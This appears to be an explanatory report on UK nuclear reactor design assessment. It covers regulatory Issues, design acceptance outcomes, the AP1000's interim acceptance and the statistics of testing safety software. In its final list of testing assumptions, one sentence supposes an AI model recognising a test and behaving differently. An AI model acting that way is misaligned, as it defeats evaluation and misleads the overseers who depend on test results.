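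The company delivered two reports on schedule in January 2015, and the regulators found both inadequate. The reports relied almost entirely on theoretical calculation and used no measurements from operating plants. They left out some significant sources, and gave an "average" source term that did not cover every operation or minor disturbance expected at the plant. They also gave no evidence for the amount of contamination fixed to surfaces.

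Meetings, a detailed letter and further technical advice over the next few months did not produce enough progress. On 2 June 2015, the regulators escalated the two actions to an Issue but did not escalate the Observation's other actions. ONR's *Definition and Justification for the Radioactive Source Terms in UK ABWR* (2015) gave Hitachi-GE six days to acknowledge the letter and 13 days to agree a resolution plan.

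In its *Resolution Plan for RI-ABWR-0001*, Hitachi-GE accepted that its calculation-based approach had not met British expectations, but maintained that the reactor was safe and that it had understood differently what it needed to show. That may well have been true. Boiling water reactors of this type had run in Japan since 1996, and the regulators had objected in the Issue that the company had not shown how radioactive the plant would be, without claiming that it was too radioactive.

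Hitachi-GE strengthened its team, hired outside contractors and moved some staff to Britain. It also obtained measurements from boiling water reactors around the world, and planned to use separate data to derive the source terms and to justify them. A source term will naturally agree with the measurements used to derive it, so agreement with other measurements is much better evidence that it is right.

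Under the new method, the engineers first estimated the radioactivity in the reactor's water and steam, then what would circulate through the other systems, and then what would settle on pipes and fuel. They produced two values for each stage. The "best estimate" was a realistic value for uses such as predicting routine discharges, and the "design basis" value was a cautious upper limit for uses such as shielding. A single value would have been either too low for safe shielding or too high for a realistic discharge forecast.

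ONR's inspectors sent 38 Queries about the new work and spent about 17 days in the main technical meetings. ONR had also commissioned an independent estimate of some of the source terms from the consultancy Studsvik, which the inspectors could compare with the company's values. On 25 November 2016, the inspectors recommended closing the Issue. They judged the source terms fit for use in the safety case and expected any further changes to be minor.

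That was almost 18 months after the Issue and 31 months after the original Observation. Hitachi-GE had planned to finish by 30 June 2016.

### Why the vendor has to find the answer

The letter on source terms listed eight requirements for an adequate definition and three for an adequate justification. For instance, the definition had to cover every system expected to contain radioactivity and show how the amount might change over time. The letter did not supply the missing numbers or prescribe a method for calculating them.

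The vendor knows the plant better than the inspectors do, so it is more likely to find a solution that doesn't cause problems elsewhere in the design. It also has to defend that solution to a future operator long after the GDA is over. If ONR devised the solution, it would also risk judging its own work.

Resolving a gap takes time. Hitachi-GE spent nine months preparing its first answer, and the regulators then told it that the approach was wrong. More detailed instructions at the start might have saved much of that time.

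The regulators gave more help than the principle suggests. Their technical advice was detailed, and according to Hitachi-GE they had pointed out the need for operating data, which comes close to choosing the method. The company then asked them to look at samples of its work in progress, to avoid going wrong for months again. Staged feedback is sensible, but by the end the inspectors were assessing a method they had helped to shape. This is partly why the separate Studsvik estimate was useful.

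### The second ABWR Issue: an inadequate risk analysis

The other Issue concerned probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how often combinations of equipment failures and human errors would lead to an accident, and how bad the accident would be. Hitachi-GE had not finished this analysis in Step 2 and offered a preliminary estimate of how often the reactor core would be damaged. ONR's *Assessment of the response to RI-ABWR-0002* (2017) says this estimate could have led to risk figures that fell short of ONR's expectations for a new reactor. The company called the estimate conservative, but the inspectors thought the work behind it was incomplete and could not tell what the real risk was.

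The inspectors then issued the Observation of August 2014, with numbered actions that asked Hitachi-GE for a project plan, enough qualified analysts, a quality assurance system, and the procedures and records for each part of the analysis. The company submitted the first major part on time at the end of December. The inspectors found shortfalls in every technical area they reviewed, along with problems in the company's staffing and quality checks. They set these out in six more Observations, two Queries and other feedback.

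ONR raised the Issue on 3 July 2015. ONR's *UK ABWR Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2015) contained four actions. Three were about how the company organised the work: a plan, qualified people and quality assurance. The fourth was to deliver the full analysis and its documentation. ONR included the first three because it doubted that the existing team and procedures would produce a corrected analysis in time.

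World Nuclear News' *Second regulatory issue raised with UK ABWR* reported that Hitachi-GE brought in internationally recognised specialists. The company delivered the new analysis in stages between September 2015 and December 2016, covering the reactor, the spent fuel pool and other facilities in different modes of operation. Hitachi-GE's *Resolution Plan for RI-ABWR-0002* had aimed to close the Issue on 1 October 2016, but ONR closed it on 7 April 2017, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, after it had been open for 21 months.

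ONR could close this Issue once it had an analysis good enough for its inspectors to assess. It did not first have to find the reactor's risk acceptable. The inspectors were still assessing the analysis when they recommended closure, and they expected that Hitachi-GE might have to make further changes. So when a headline reports that a vendor has "cleared" its last Issue, the regulator may not yet have judged the reactor's risk acceptable.

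Neither Issue stopped the rest of the review. The ABWR went through an older, four-step version of GDA, and ONR let it enter the last step with both Issues open. Although both closed later than planned, the assessment finished in December 2017, as Hitachi-GE had forecast the year before. An open Issue puts final acceptance at risk, but inspectors can keep working on other topics.

### Changes to equipment on the UK HPR1000

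Both ABWR Issues were about missing analysis. Observations can also accompany changes to the plant itself, as in the mechanical engineering assessment of the UK HPR1000, the Chinese-designed pressurised water reactor that ONR accepted in 2022.

ONR closed four Observations in that topic. They dealt with relevant good practice, nuclear lifting operations, ventilation performance, and equipment qualification, which means showing that equipment will work in the conditions it may face. Lifting is a safety problem because cranes move very heavy loads near the fuel. During refuelling, for example, a crane lifts the head off the reactor vessel, and dropping it could damage the vessel or the fuel inside.

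By the end, the vendor had improved the fuel-handling equipment and the crane at the spent fuel pool, and had reduced the risks of lifting the vessel head as far as reasonably practicable. ONR's conclusions list these improvements separately from the four closed Observations, so it's unclear which Observation led to which improvement. The lifting Observation probably led to the crane improvement, but the vendor's engineers may also have found improvements through their own analysis.

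Across all topics, ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) reports 95 design modifications that came from work done specifically for the GDA. The final frozen design includes all of them.

### What the counts mean

The table gives the totals for the two most recent designs to complete a GDA. The ABWR figures come from ONR's *Summary of the GDA Assessment of Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy, Ltd.’s UK ABWR* (2017).

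| Design | Queries | Observations | Issues | Who raised them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ABWR | 1,519 | 82 | 2 | ONR and the environmental regulators |
| UK HPR1000 | 1,681 | 56 | No figure in ONR's headline totals | ONR |

Regulators raised fewer Observations on the HPR1000 than on the ABWR, but that doesn't show the HPR1000 had the better safety case. One reason is that the two totals cover different regulators, though this explains little of the difference because the environmental regulators raised only three of the ABWR's 82 Observations.

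Queries and Observations also vary in how much they cover. The 38 Queries about the ABWR's source terms contained 116 separate questions. Eight of the 82 Observations concerned probabilistic safety analysis, and another team of inspectors might have combined those eight into two or three with more actions in each. The grade does not always show how serious a question was, either. ONR's letter escalating the risk analysis cited two Queries among its evidence of shortfalls.

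Adding up totals from individual reports can lead to double counting. In a report on gaseous discharges from the ABWR, Cailes, an Environment Agency assessor, counted one Issue, two Observations and eight Queries. The Issue must be the one on source terms, since that was the only one the environmental regulators raised jointly with ONR. It also affected several other topics, so adding up their totals would count it again each time.

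A larger problem is that the number of Observations depends on both how many shortfalls exist and what fraction of them the inspectors find. If inspectors raise about one Observation for each shortfall they find, a total of 56 could mean that a safety case had 70 shortfalls and they found 80% of them, leaving 14 undiscovered. It could equally mean that the case had 280 and they found 20%, leaving 224. These numbers are invented, but the published totals don't show whether a low count reflects a good case or a superficial review.

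ONR did not always close an Observation because the problem was resolved. It reported that Hitachi-GE had resolved all 82 Observations by November 2017. But ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation* (2015) closed the original Observation on risk analysis because ONR had escalated it to an Issue, and the problem took another 19 months to resolve.

The counts show that the regulators demanded a lot of new work on designs they eventually accepted, which is some evidence against the suspicion that GDA approves whatever a vendor submits. The ABWR's problems were concentrated in four areas, which account for almost half of its Observations: mechanical engineering (11), reactor chemistry (11), control and instrumentation (nine) and probabilistic safety analysis (eight).

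ONR raised 26 of the 56 HPR1000 Observations, and nearly two-thirds of the Queries, in the final step. Early steps can catch fundamental problems, but inspectors find many shortfalls only when they read the detailed evidence. In Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR assessment, ONR raised no Issues and just two Observations, one of which concerned probabilistic safety analysis, as with the ABWR. This was a good start, but the HPR1000 record suggests that it is a poor guide to how many Observations to expect in Step 3.

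Design changes are a more direct measure of what a review achieved, but also an imperfect one. ONR records 82 changes proposed for the UK EPR during its GDA. The regulators had agreed 28 by the end of the last step. The other 54 came afterwards, in the vendor's answers to the problems still open at that stage, known as GDA issues. Some of the first 28 came from experience on other EPR projects rather than from the regulators' questions, so the total overstates what the regulators alone achieved. It also counts a minor correction the same as a new crane. The regulators also raised a Regulatory Issue about the EPR's control systems.

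### When the vendor disagrees

A vendor that challenges a decision first raises it with the person who made it and that person's managers, then with the Chief Nuclear Inspector. After that, ONR offers a formal review, which covers only how the decision was made.

The review could establish that an inspector had ignored a relevant document or failed to follow ONR's procedures. It would be less useful to a vendor who thinks the inspectors demanded too much evidence, because inspectors can do that while following every procedure. ONR also conducts the review itself. A court could examine whether ONR had acted lawfully, as it can with other public bodies, but judges are generally reluctant to replace a specialist regulator's technical judgement with their own.

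Some protection comes before ONR issues a decision. The report that recommended closing the Issue on risk analysis went to a second principal inspector for peer review, then to the head of the specialism for acceptance, and through a check for factual accuracy. These steps took about two months. They make it less likely that a decision will depend on one inspector's mistake or unusual opinion, whether for or against the vendor.

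## What does a design acceptance confirmation promise, and what does it leave open?

When ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC), it states that it is confident a company could build and operate the design with acceptable safety and security on any site that fits the generic site envelope. ONR also undertakes not to repeat the assessment it has done. The DAC does not give anyone permission to build, and it leaves a long list of work for whichever company eventually builds the reactor.

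### The possible outcomes

A review can end in four ways, according to ONR's guidance.

| Outcome | When | ONR's judgement | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA statement | After Step 2, or after a Step 3 of limited scope | The design could potentially meet British standards | Detailed assessment of whatever ONR has not yet examined |
| Interim DAC | After Step 3 | ONR is largely satisfied, but significant problems are still open | The listed GDA issues, then site-specific work |
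| DAC | After Step 3 | ONR is confident in the design, and no GDA issue is open | Assessment Findings and site-specific work |
| No DAC | After Step 3 | The design or its safety or security case has an unacceptable shortfall | Whatever further work the vendor proposes |

ONR also issues GDA statements at the start and end of Step 1, but these only record that the review has begun and what it will cover. ONR has not yet issued a refusal, and one would not have to be final, because the vendor could do more work and try again.

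The Environment Agency makes its own decision on the Statement of Design Acceptability (SoDA), and also labels it "interim" if significant but resolvable problems remain. A design could therefore satisfy one regulator before the other. ONR says the regulators intend to issue their joint decision in a single document under the framework due by spring 2027.

### What acceptance changes for the next company

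The company that builds the plant is usually not the vendor that went through GDA. This company, the "licensee", needs a nuclear site licence and has to adapt the generic safety case to its own site. If the site-specific case relies on a valid DAC, ONR will not reassess the aspects it has already assessed unless the vendor or licensee changes the design in a way that affects them.

A design change can require ONR to reassess more than the part that changed. Suppose a licensee fits larger cooling pumps that draw more electricity. ONR may need to reassess the pumps, the backup generators that have to start them and the fault calculations that assumed the old flow rate, but it would have no reason to reassess the design of the spent fuel pool's crane.

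The DAC has no binding legal status. *Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process*, by Jones, Moscrop and colleagues, describes ONR and the Environment Agency as giving vendors technical advice during GDA rather than exercising their regulatory powers. Those powers apply once there is a licensee. A licence alone does not allow construction to start. ONR can set legally binding hold points, and the licensee needs ONR's specific permission before beginning any construction that matters for nuclear safety.

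ONR has changed its position on whether a company needs a DAC. In 2017 it wrote that it would require one before it considered letting anyone build an AP1000. Its 2024 guidance allows a company to apply for a licence for a design that has never been through GDA, and in 2026 ONR reported that some organisations were skipping GDA. Even if a design has no DAC, ONR still requires evidence equivalent to Step 3 before it will release the hold point for nuclear safety-related construction.

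Legal responsibility for safety stays with the licensee, even if the generic safety case contains an error that nobody noticed before ONR issued the DAC. The vendor wrote that case, and ONR's inspectors read only a sample of it before ONR accepted it. The licensee therefore needs its own engineers who understand the design well enough to find mistakes in it.

### Why acceptance expires

All GDA outputs are valid for ten years. ONR chose that period to match the safety reviews that operators of existing nuclear plants must carry out every ten years. If new information emerges sooner, such as a design change or a revised engineering standard, ONR has to consider whether the output is still valid.

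To renew a DAC, the vendor reviews its safety and security cases as an operator would review those of a running plant. ONR expects this to take less work than the original assessment, but renewal may require design improvements that have become reasonably practicable since then. An unchanged design can therefore meet the ALARP test one year and fail it ten years later because a safety measure that used to cost too much has become cheap. A DAC lasts ten years, so the AP1000's expires in March 2027 and the UK ABWR's in December 2027.

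Plants abroad are one source of new information. During the AP1000 assessment, engineers testing the hot systems of a Chinese AP1000 found a new source of debris that could help block the screens through which cooling water recirculates. Trials in a control room simulator also showed that some of the human error probabilities in the risk analysis were no longer justified. ONR discussed both findings with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before issuing the DAC, according to ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017). If similar findings emerged after a DAC, ONR would have to decide whether its acceptance still held.

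### GDA issues and Assessment Findings

ONR has two main ways to carry unfinished work forward. A GDA issue is a problem that the regulators consider significant but resolvable, and ONR will not consider permitting nuclear safety-related construction until it is resolved. An Assessment Finding is a matter for the future licensee to settle during detailed design, purchasing, construction or commissioning.

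ONR should use an Assessment Finding only where the generic case is already sufficient and further evidence will be needed later. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

- The answer depends on information about the site.
- It depends on the licensee's design choices.
- It concerns features or choices specific to the operator.
- It depends on how the licensee organises itself.
- The plant has to be at some stage of construction or commissioning first.
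- It needs more design detail than ONR can reasonably expect during GDA.

In the made-up example of the backup cooling pumps, if the vendor has shown that a pump of the stated size keeps the fuel cool but the licensee has yet to choose a manufacturer, the test results for the actual pump can be an Assessment Finding. If the vendor has not shown that a pump of that size is enough, the generic case is insufficient, and ONR would have to treat the gap as a GDA issue or refuse the DAC rather than leave it to the licensee.

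In the AP1000 assessment, ONR also used the label "minor shortfall" for matters that did not require the licensee to take any specific action. The label applied only to matters that required no design change or further proof and did not weaken ONR's confidence in the design.

ONR accepted the AP1000 design but raised 708 Assessment Findings on it. Many findings of this kind require evidence that can't exist until a manufacturer has built and tested the equipment. The total doesn't show how many are routine and how many could lead to an expensive change, so a buyer would have to go through them one by one.

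ONR learned from the UK EPR, the design under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, that the deadlines for closing findings also matter. At the end of that assessment, it prescribed 17 points during construction by which licensees had to close particular findings. These did not match the four hold points in the licensee's schedule. After a workshop with the industry, ONR stopped prescribing deadlines and left the licensee to propose them when the two agree the construction schedule.

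This is more practical, but it lets a licensee short of time argue for closing a finding later, when more of the plant has been built and any change is more expensive. ONR can still refuse to release a hold point, so the arrangement works only if inspectors track which findings must be settled before the next concrete pour.

### The AP1000: five years on an interim acceptance

Westinghouse submitted its first safety case for the AP1000 in December 2008. ONR found that the case was not coherent and relied too heavily on a document derived from Westinghouse's American application. A revision a year later had the same weakness. The inspectors used Westinghouse's answers to their questions to fill the gaps and complete their assessment. Westinghouse delivered a consolidated safety case on 30 March 2011, too late for ONR to assess it in the final step.

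ONR issued an interim DAC that December with 51 GDA issues attached. One required Westinghouse to submit a consolidated safety case for the frozen design. ONR had therefore declared its confidence in the reactor before assessing the document meant to bring the whole safety argument together. It had years of technical answers to rely on, but a future licensee could not easily have traced the argument from claim to evidence.

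Another issue concerned the AP1000's "passive" cooling, which uses forces such as gravity and natural circulation instead of powered pumps. In some faults, a heat exchanger in a large tank of water takes heat from the reactor. The water boils, the steam condenses inside the containment building, and most of the condensed water runs back into the tank. ONR did not think Westinghouse had justified its assumption about how much water would fail to return.

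A simplified calculation shows why this mattered. If the tank holds M tonnes of usable water, b tonnes boil off each hour and a fraction r returns, the water lasts for

M / (b × (1 − r)) hours.

With made-up values of 1,000 tonnes, 20 tonnes an hour and a 95% return, the water lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If only 90% returns, it lasts 500 hours. An error of five percentage points in one assumption would halve the time. (In a real reactor the boiling slows as the fuel cools, so the sum is more complicated.)

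The problem affected every AP1000 in the world. Westinghouse ran physical tests, changed the plant, revised its analysis methods and altered its claims about how the reactor reaches a stable shutdown. ONR says its own evaluation and the NRC's strongly influenced the final result.

An interim DAC does not force a vendor to hurry. Westinghouse paused the AP1000's GDA in 2011 and did not resume until 2014, by which time a developer called NuGen planned to build three AP1000s at Moorside in Cumbria. The UK EPR had received its interim acceptance at the same time as the AP1000, and World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011) expected about another year of work. The EPR had a full DAC by December 2012, but the AP1000 took more than five years.

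The EPR started with 31 GDA issues, but this does not explain the difference. Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse pauses at end of UK reactor generic design approval process* reported that Kevin Allars, the regulator's director for nuclear new build, warned against using the totals to judge which design was further ahead, because the issues varied in size.

The pause also created work for the British assessors, because Westinghouse had kept developing its standard plant for other countries. When the company set a new Design Reference Point of 31 January 2015, ONR's inspectors had to consider 63 changes in the two categories with the greatest potential effect on safety, and nine more changes followed.

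In the closing phase, Westinghouse submitted about 600 documents and answered about 500 questions, and the two sides held about 1,020 meetings. ONR's staff spent almost 6,000 working days on this phase, and Westinghouse paid around £11.5 million for their work. ONR closed the first GDA issue on 14 October 2016 and the last on 21 March 2017, and its Chief Nuclear Inspector confirmed the DAC three days later. The Environment Agency had been waiting for answers on two issues it shared with ONR. The answers satisfied it, and it issued a full SoDA, as it explains in the *Supplement to the decision document AP1000*.

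Toshiba, NuGen's owner, abandoned Moorside in 2018. No licensee has ever taken over the AP1000's 708 findings.

### Does an interim acceptance create pressure to finish?

Once ONR has publicly declared its confidence in a design and a developer has chosen a site, both have a lot to lose if the last open issue cannot be resolved. Inspectors might then accept a weak answer that they would have rejected at the start.

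Timing influenced the first interim acceptances. World Nuclear News reported that the mid-2011 deadline came mainly from national energy security objectives, and that about halfway through the assessment it became clear that some technical issues would have to wait. The regulators could either miss the deadline by even further or accept the designs with conditions.

ONR formally closed all 51 AP1000 issues within 23 weeks, after more than two years of work. These dates look suspicious too, but the closure process could explain them. ONR could not formally close an issue until it had approved the final assessment report, and many issues affected the same safety case chapters, which Westinghouse was still redrafting in early 2017.

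ONR concluded that Westinghouse's finished safety case addressed the regulator's comments on the 2010 version "to a certain extent" and "generally" resolved its other concerns. ONR accepted the case for the purpose of closing the GDA, but said the future licensee still had a great deal of work to do on it. This is a lower standard than the phrase "all issues closed" might suggest, though ONR did not claim that the case was complete.

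However, the inspectors kept finding serious problems after the interim acceptance, and their response to one of them suggests that they didn't merely want to finish. While checking Westinghouse's demonstration that the reactor's major vessels met an American design code, they found evidence of a potential breach of the code, with possible safety implications for AP1000s already under construction abroad. ONR told the other regulators and worked with the NRC on inspections at Westinghouse's headquarters.

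ONR also had formal safeguards. It issues an interim DAC only if it judges that the vendor has a credible plan for resolving every issue, and it publishes the issues and the plans. For the AP1000, each inspector had to defend closing an issue before a panel of GDA managers, chaired by the head of GDA. The same panel made the initial decision to award the DAC, with oversight from ONR's independent assurance staff. A board chaired by a deputy chief inspector then ratified the decision, and the Chief Nuclear Inspector confirmed it.

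The panel is the weak point because its members were running the programme they were judging. The later checks were more independent of the programme but still internal to ONR. ONR also published 42 technical reports giving its reasons for closing the 51 issues, which helps because an outside engineer could challenge those reasons.

The bar on construction is probably the most important safeguard. An interim DAC would be much more dangerous if the developer could start building while the vendor worked on the remaining issues, because every month of construction would make a bad answer more expensive to reject. But the bar also gives the developer a strong motive to push for those issues to be closed, so some pressure to accept a bad answer remains.

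ONR now expects to need a further period to resolve GDA issues only in exceptional cases. The UK ABWR and UK HPR1000 both went straight to a full DAC.

### Stopping after Step 2

The vendors of the BWRX-300 and the Holtec SMR-300 chose to stop after Step 2, and ONR issued GDA statements that it had found no "fundamental shortfall" in either design. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300 Step 2 Summary Report* (2025) defines this as a shortfall that could prevent ONR from permitting construction, in effect because the design cannot meet ONR's expectations. A favourable statement is therefore good evidence that nothing fundamental rules the design out, but much weaker evidence that the finished plant would be acceptable.

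How much weaker it is depends on what material the inspectors had to review. GE Vernova Hitachi said the BWRX-300 was at an advanced concept stage. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment Step 2 Statement for the BWRX-300* (2025) notes that the company had mainly analysed accidents that begin while the reactor is producing power. Analyses of the other operating modes, and of events away from the reactor, were not available. For the parts of the station outside the main power buildings, the company had established only the requirements.

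Three Regulatory Observations on the BWRX-300 remained open, concerning the diversity of the control systems, design for decommissioning, and coolant leaks that operators could not isolate. Holtec's SMR-300 finished with 14 open, and ONR agreed credible plans for resolving all of them. The difference doesn't mean Holtec's design is worse. Such counts are hard to compare in general, and ONR had already assessed a related boiling water reactor, the UK ABWR, so it did not repeat that work where the BWRX-300 was the same or very similar.

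A two-step review produces no GDA issues or Assessment Findings. Its open Observations pass to the licensee, who must resolve them before nuclear construction starts. The statement lasts ten years, like a DAC, but ONR's promise is more qualified. ONR will avoid reassessing what it found adequate "wherever possible", but warns that it may have to re-examine some aspects as the design develops.

The statement is still useful because it should settle much of the design question for a site licence application. To grant a licence, ONR must be confident that the design is suitable for deployment, and it says this requirement broadly matches what it expects at Step 2. But permission to build needs Step 3-level evidence, which neither vendor has yet put through a British assessment.

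Holtec called the result "strong independent validation of the SMR-300 reactor's safety case", according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec SMR design clears key UK regulatory stage*. This overstates the result, because the regulators had not yet assessed the detailed evidence. EDF, which is working with Holtec on a possible plant at Cottam in Nottinghamshire, said more cautiously that the statement would let the partners move on to a site-specific design assessment. The BWRX-300 also has a potential British customer in the developer SGE, which envisages 14 of the reactors on three sites, with the first in commercial operation in 2034, according to The Construction Index's *SGE, Origin agree to work together on UK nuclear operations*.

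Both vendors want to sell a standard design in several countries, so delaying the detailed British assessment is risky. ONR warned GE Vernova Hitachi that if it waited for a British site before dealing with the outstanding matters, the design might be too mature to incorporate risk reduction measures without significant cost and delay. A vendor that stops at Step 2 can therefore lose part of the benefit of an early review, unless it acts on ONR's findings while still designing plants for other countries.

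## How did the regulators judge software that testing could not prove reliable?

Testing alone could not realistically have shown that the UK EPR's protection software was as reliable as the vendor first claimed. The regulators accepted the software after the vendor lowered its reliability claim, cut most of the software's incoming connections from less important systems, and added a backup that contains no computer. They also wanted evidence of how engineers had produced the software, and independent checks of the finished code.

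Software needs different treatment from a pump, whose parts break at a rate engineers can estimate from the records of similar pumps. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails when it meets a situation that its programmers handled wrongly, and it will usually fail again whenever that situation recurs. Nobody knows how many such mistakes remain in a large program, or how often the plant will trigger them.

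### Two systems that could fail together

A reactor's control system keeps the plant within its normal limits. Its protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling if the plant goes outside those limits. The protection system is there partly in case the control system fails, so no single fault should disable both.

The UK EPR's main protection system ran on a computer platform called Teleperm XS. A second computer platform, Siemens' SPPA-T2000, ran most of the normal controls and also provided backup protection. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose nuclear directorate became ONR in 2011, thought the whole arrangement was too complex. On 16 April 2009 it raised a Regulatory Issue, its most serious kind of notice, in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009).

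One concern was that the same company had originally developed both platforms and that they exchanged a lot of information. A mistake in one might therefore also be present in the other, or spread to it.

Another was the direction in which messages could travel. Nuclear engineers sort equipment into classes, with Class 1 the most important for safety. Under British practice, a safety system may send information to lower-class systems but not receive any from them. The EPR's lower-class systems could send signals into the protection system, including some that permitted or vetoed its actions. In a hypothetical example, a faulty workstation could control the reactor incorrectly and also veto the protection system's response.

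The operators could not fully make up for this by hand, because the control room had no Class 1 displays or manual controls.

The vendor's risk analysis also assumed very high reliability. EDF and Areva assumed that Teleperm XS would fail once in every 100,000 times the plant needed it, and SPPA-T2000 once in every 10,000. Multiplying these figures gives a 1 in a billion chance that both fail. According to HSE, nuclear standards and guidance normally allow no claim better than 1 in 10,000 for a system of this kind. At Sizewell B, the combined claim for a computerised system and a separate hardware one was 1 in 10 million.

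Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems fail independently. Let p₁ and p₂ be their separate failure probabilities, and let q be the chance that a shared fault disables both. The chance of losing both is then approximately

q + p₁p₂.

If the probability of a shared fault, q, is 1 in a million, the total probability of failure is also about 1 in a million, a thousand times worse than the vendor's figure of 1 in a billion. To defend that figure, the vendor would have had to show that shared faults were even rarer than that.

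Extra copies of the same computer don't solve this problem, because if they all run the same faulty program, they can all fail at the same moment. The EPR's protection system has four sets of equipment, called trains, and acts if any two of them call for action, so it fails only if at least three trains fail together. If each train independently failed once in 100 demands, the system would fail about once in 250,000 demands. This calculation covers random hardware failures but not a fault in software that all four trains share.

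The vendor couldn't just claim more modest reliability figures, either, because its own sensitivity study indicated that more credible ones would push the plant's estimated risk close to or above the Basic Safety Level, the upper limit of tolerable risk. HSE asked EDF and Areva to find ways of relying less on the software and to consider a hardware backup. The EPR under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland already had one, and HSE argued that this suggested a backup was reasonably practicable. Under the ALARP test, the vendor then had to justify leaving it out of a British plant.

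### The joint statement and the vendor's changes

HSE sent its letter to the French regulator, ASN, and planned to share it with the American and Finnish regulators. The British, French and Finnish regulators had all raised similar concerns while assessing slightly different versions of the EPR, and they published a joint statement on 2 November 2009. According to ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), the original design did not comply with the principle that control and safety systems should be independent, because of the "very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between them.

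The regulators expected the solutions to be similar, but allowed different forms of backup as long as they were equally safe. Their statement made it harder for the vendor to treat the objection as peculiar to Britain. A later common position from the OECD-NEA, an intergovernmental nuclear agency, extended it to other parts of the EPR's control systems.

EDF and Areva agreed to several changes. Network messages would travel only outwards from the protection system, and the companies would have to justify each exception individually. Operators would get Class 1 displays and manual controls. A new Non-Computerised Safety System would protect the plant if both computer platforms failed. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) records that the companies also revised their reliability claims.

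| System | Original claim: fails on demand | Revised claim: fails on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-Computerised Safety System | Not in the design | 1 in 1,000 |

The three revised figures still multiply to 1 in a billion, but the claim no longer depends on the two computer platforms being almost perfectly independent. If the chance of a fault that disables both platforms is 1 in a million, the original design fails about once in a million demands. Adding a separate backup that fails once in 1,000 demands reduces the chance of losing all three systems to about 1 in a billion.

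This still assumes that the backup covers the fault in question and shares nothing important with the computers. The same faulty sensor could send wrong readings to all three systems, for instance. ONR later asked the vendor to justify its claims for every component shared between lines of protection.

HSE closed the Issue in November 2010, after 19 months. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue*, HSE was satisfied that the companies had addressed most of the key actions. HSE moved the rest to a Regulatory Observation. The vendor had agreed to a better design but still had to show that the software would work.

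### Production excellence and independent checks

ONR's method for judging safety software has two parts, which it calls "production excellence" and "independent confidence building". The current version is in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), an ONR guide for inspectors. An earlier edition applied to the EPR.

A company demonstrates production excellence by showing that it worked to a high standard at every stage, from writing the specification to commissioning the finished system. It should follow recognised software standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check it against its specification. These steps are meant to prevent mistakes or catch them early.

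For the second part, a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably using different methods. One method is static analysis, in which engineers examine the code without running it. Another is to compare the programmers' source code with the machine code that the computer will run, because the compiler, the program that translates one into the other, can introduce errors.

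The EPR assessment shows why the compiler matters. ONR found that the vendor planned to run some of its tests on a simulator whose code came from a different compiler version than the plant's code. The tests would therefore have checked a slightly different program. ONR left the future licensee to show that the difference was harmless.

A company can offset some weakness in one part with extra strength in the other, but ONR expects both to be sound. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the company has to correct them, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

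The amount of evidence ONR requires depends on how reliable the software is claimed to be. Without a sufficiently robust justification, ONR generally does not accept a claim that a computer-based system's probability of failing when the plant needs it is lower than about 3 in 10. The lowest failure probability it considers justifiable for any single system is 1 in 10,000, although it accepts that better engineering techniques might one day support a lower figure.

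ONR also limits how far companies can multiply weak reliability claims together. If three low-integrity computer systems each fail 3 times in 10, multiplication gives about a 1 in 37 chance that all three fail together. ONR would normally allow a combined claim of only about 1 in 10, because it is hard to tell whether the systems share software faults. Where the most important safety functions require diverse systems and one of them uses a computer, ONR expects one of the others not to. EDF and Areva accepted this arrangement.

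Independence remained a concern on later designs. In September 2019, ONR inspectors raised an Observation about it for the UK HPR1000 in *Demonstration of independence between C&I systems*.

### Why testing runs out

Suppose a protection system fails on a fraction p of the demands it meets. As with an inspector's random sample of calculations, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the true failure probability is no worse than p needs that chance to be no more than 1 − C:

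(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.0001 and C = 0.99, n is about 46,050, which matches the figure of around 46,000 in ONR's guide. When p is small, n is about 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 3/p at 95%, so showing that p is ten times smaller takes about ten times as many trials. The last column below assumes that each trial takes ten minutes and that the tester has one rig.

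| Claimed failure probability | Trials, 95% confidence | Trials, 99% confidence | Time for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 32 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 320 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | Nearly 9 years |

The last row shows the EPR's original claim for Teleperm XS. More test rigs would shorten the time needed, but the vendor would still have to devise several hundred thousand suitable trials and judge every result.

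Here, "99% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 1% chance of passing every trial. It does not mean there is a 99% probability that the system is better than this, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

The formula also relies on several assumptions, and each can fail in practice:

- The trials must be representative of the demands the system will meet in service. Accidents that nobody has foreseen will be missing from them. An AI model that can recognise a test and behave differently would also break this assumption.
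- They must be independent. Replaying one pump failure 46,000 times tells the tester little more than playing it once.
- The tester must recognise every failure. A wrong response that nobody notices counts as a success.
- The system must stay the same. Strictly, a correction creates a new program, and the count starts again.
- No trial may fail. If one does, the same claim needs about 66,400 trials in total, even if the tester could leave the fault in place.

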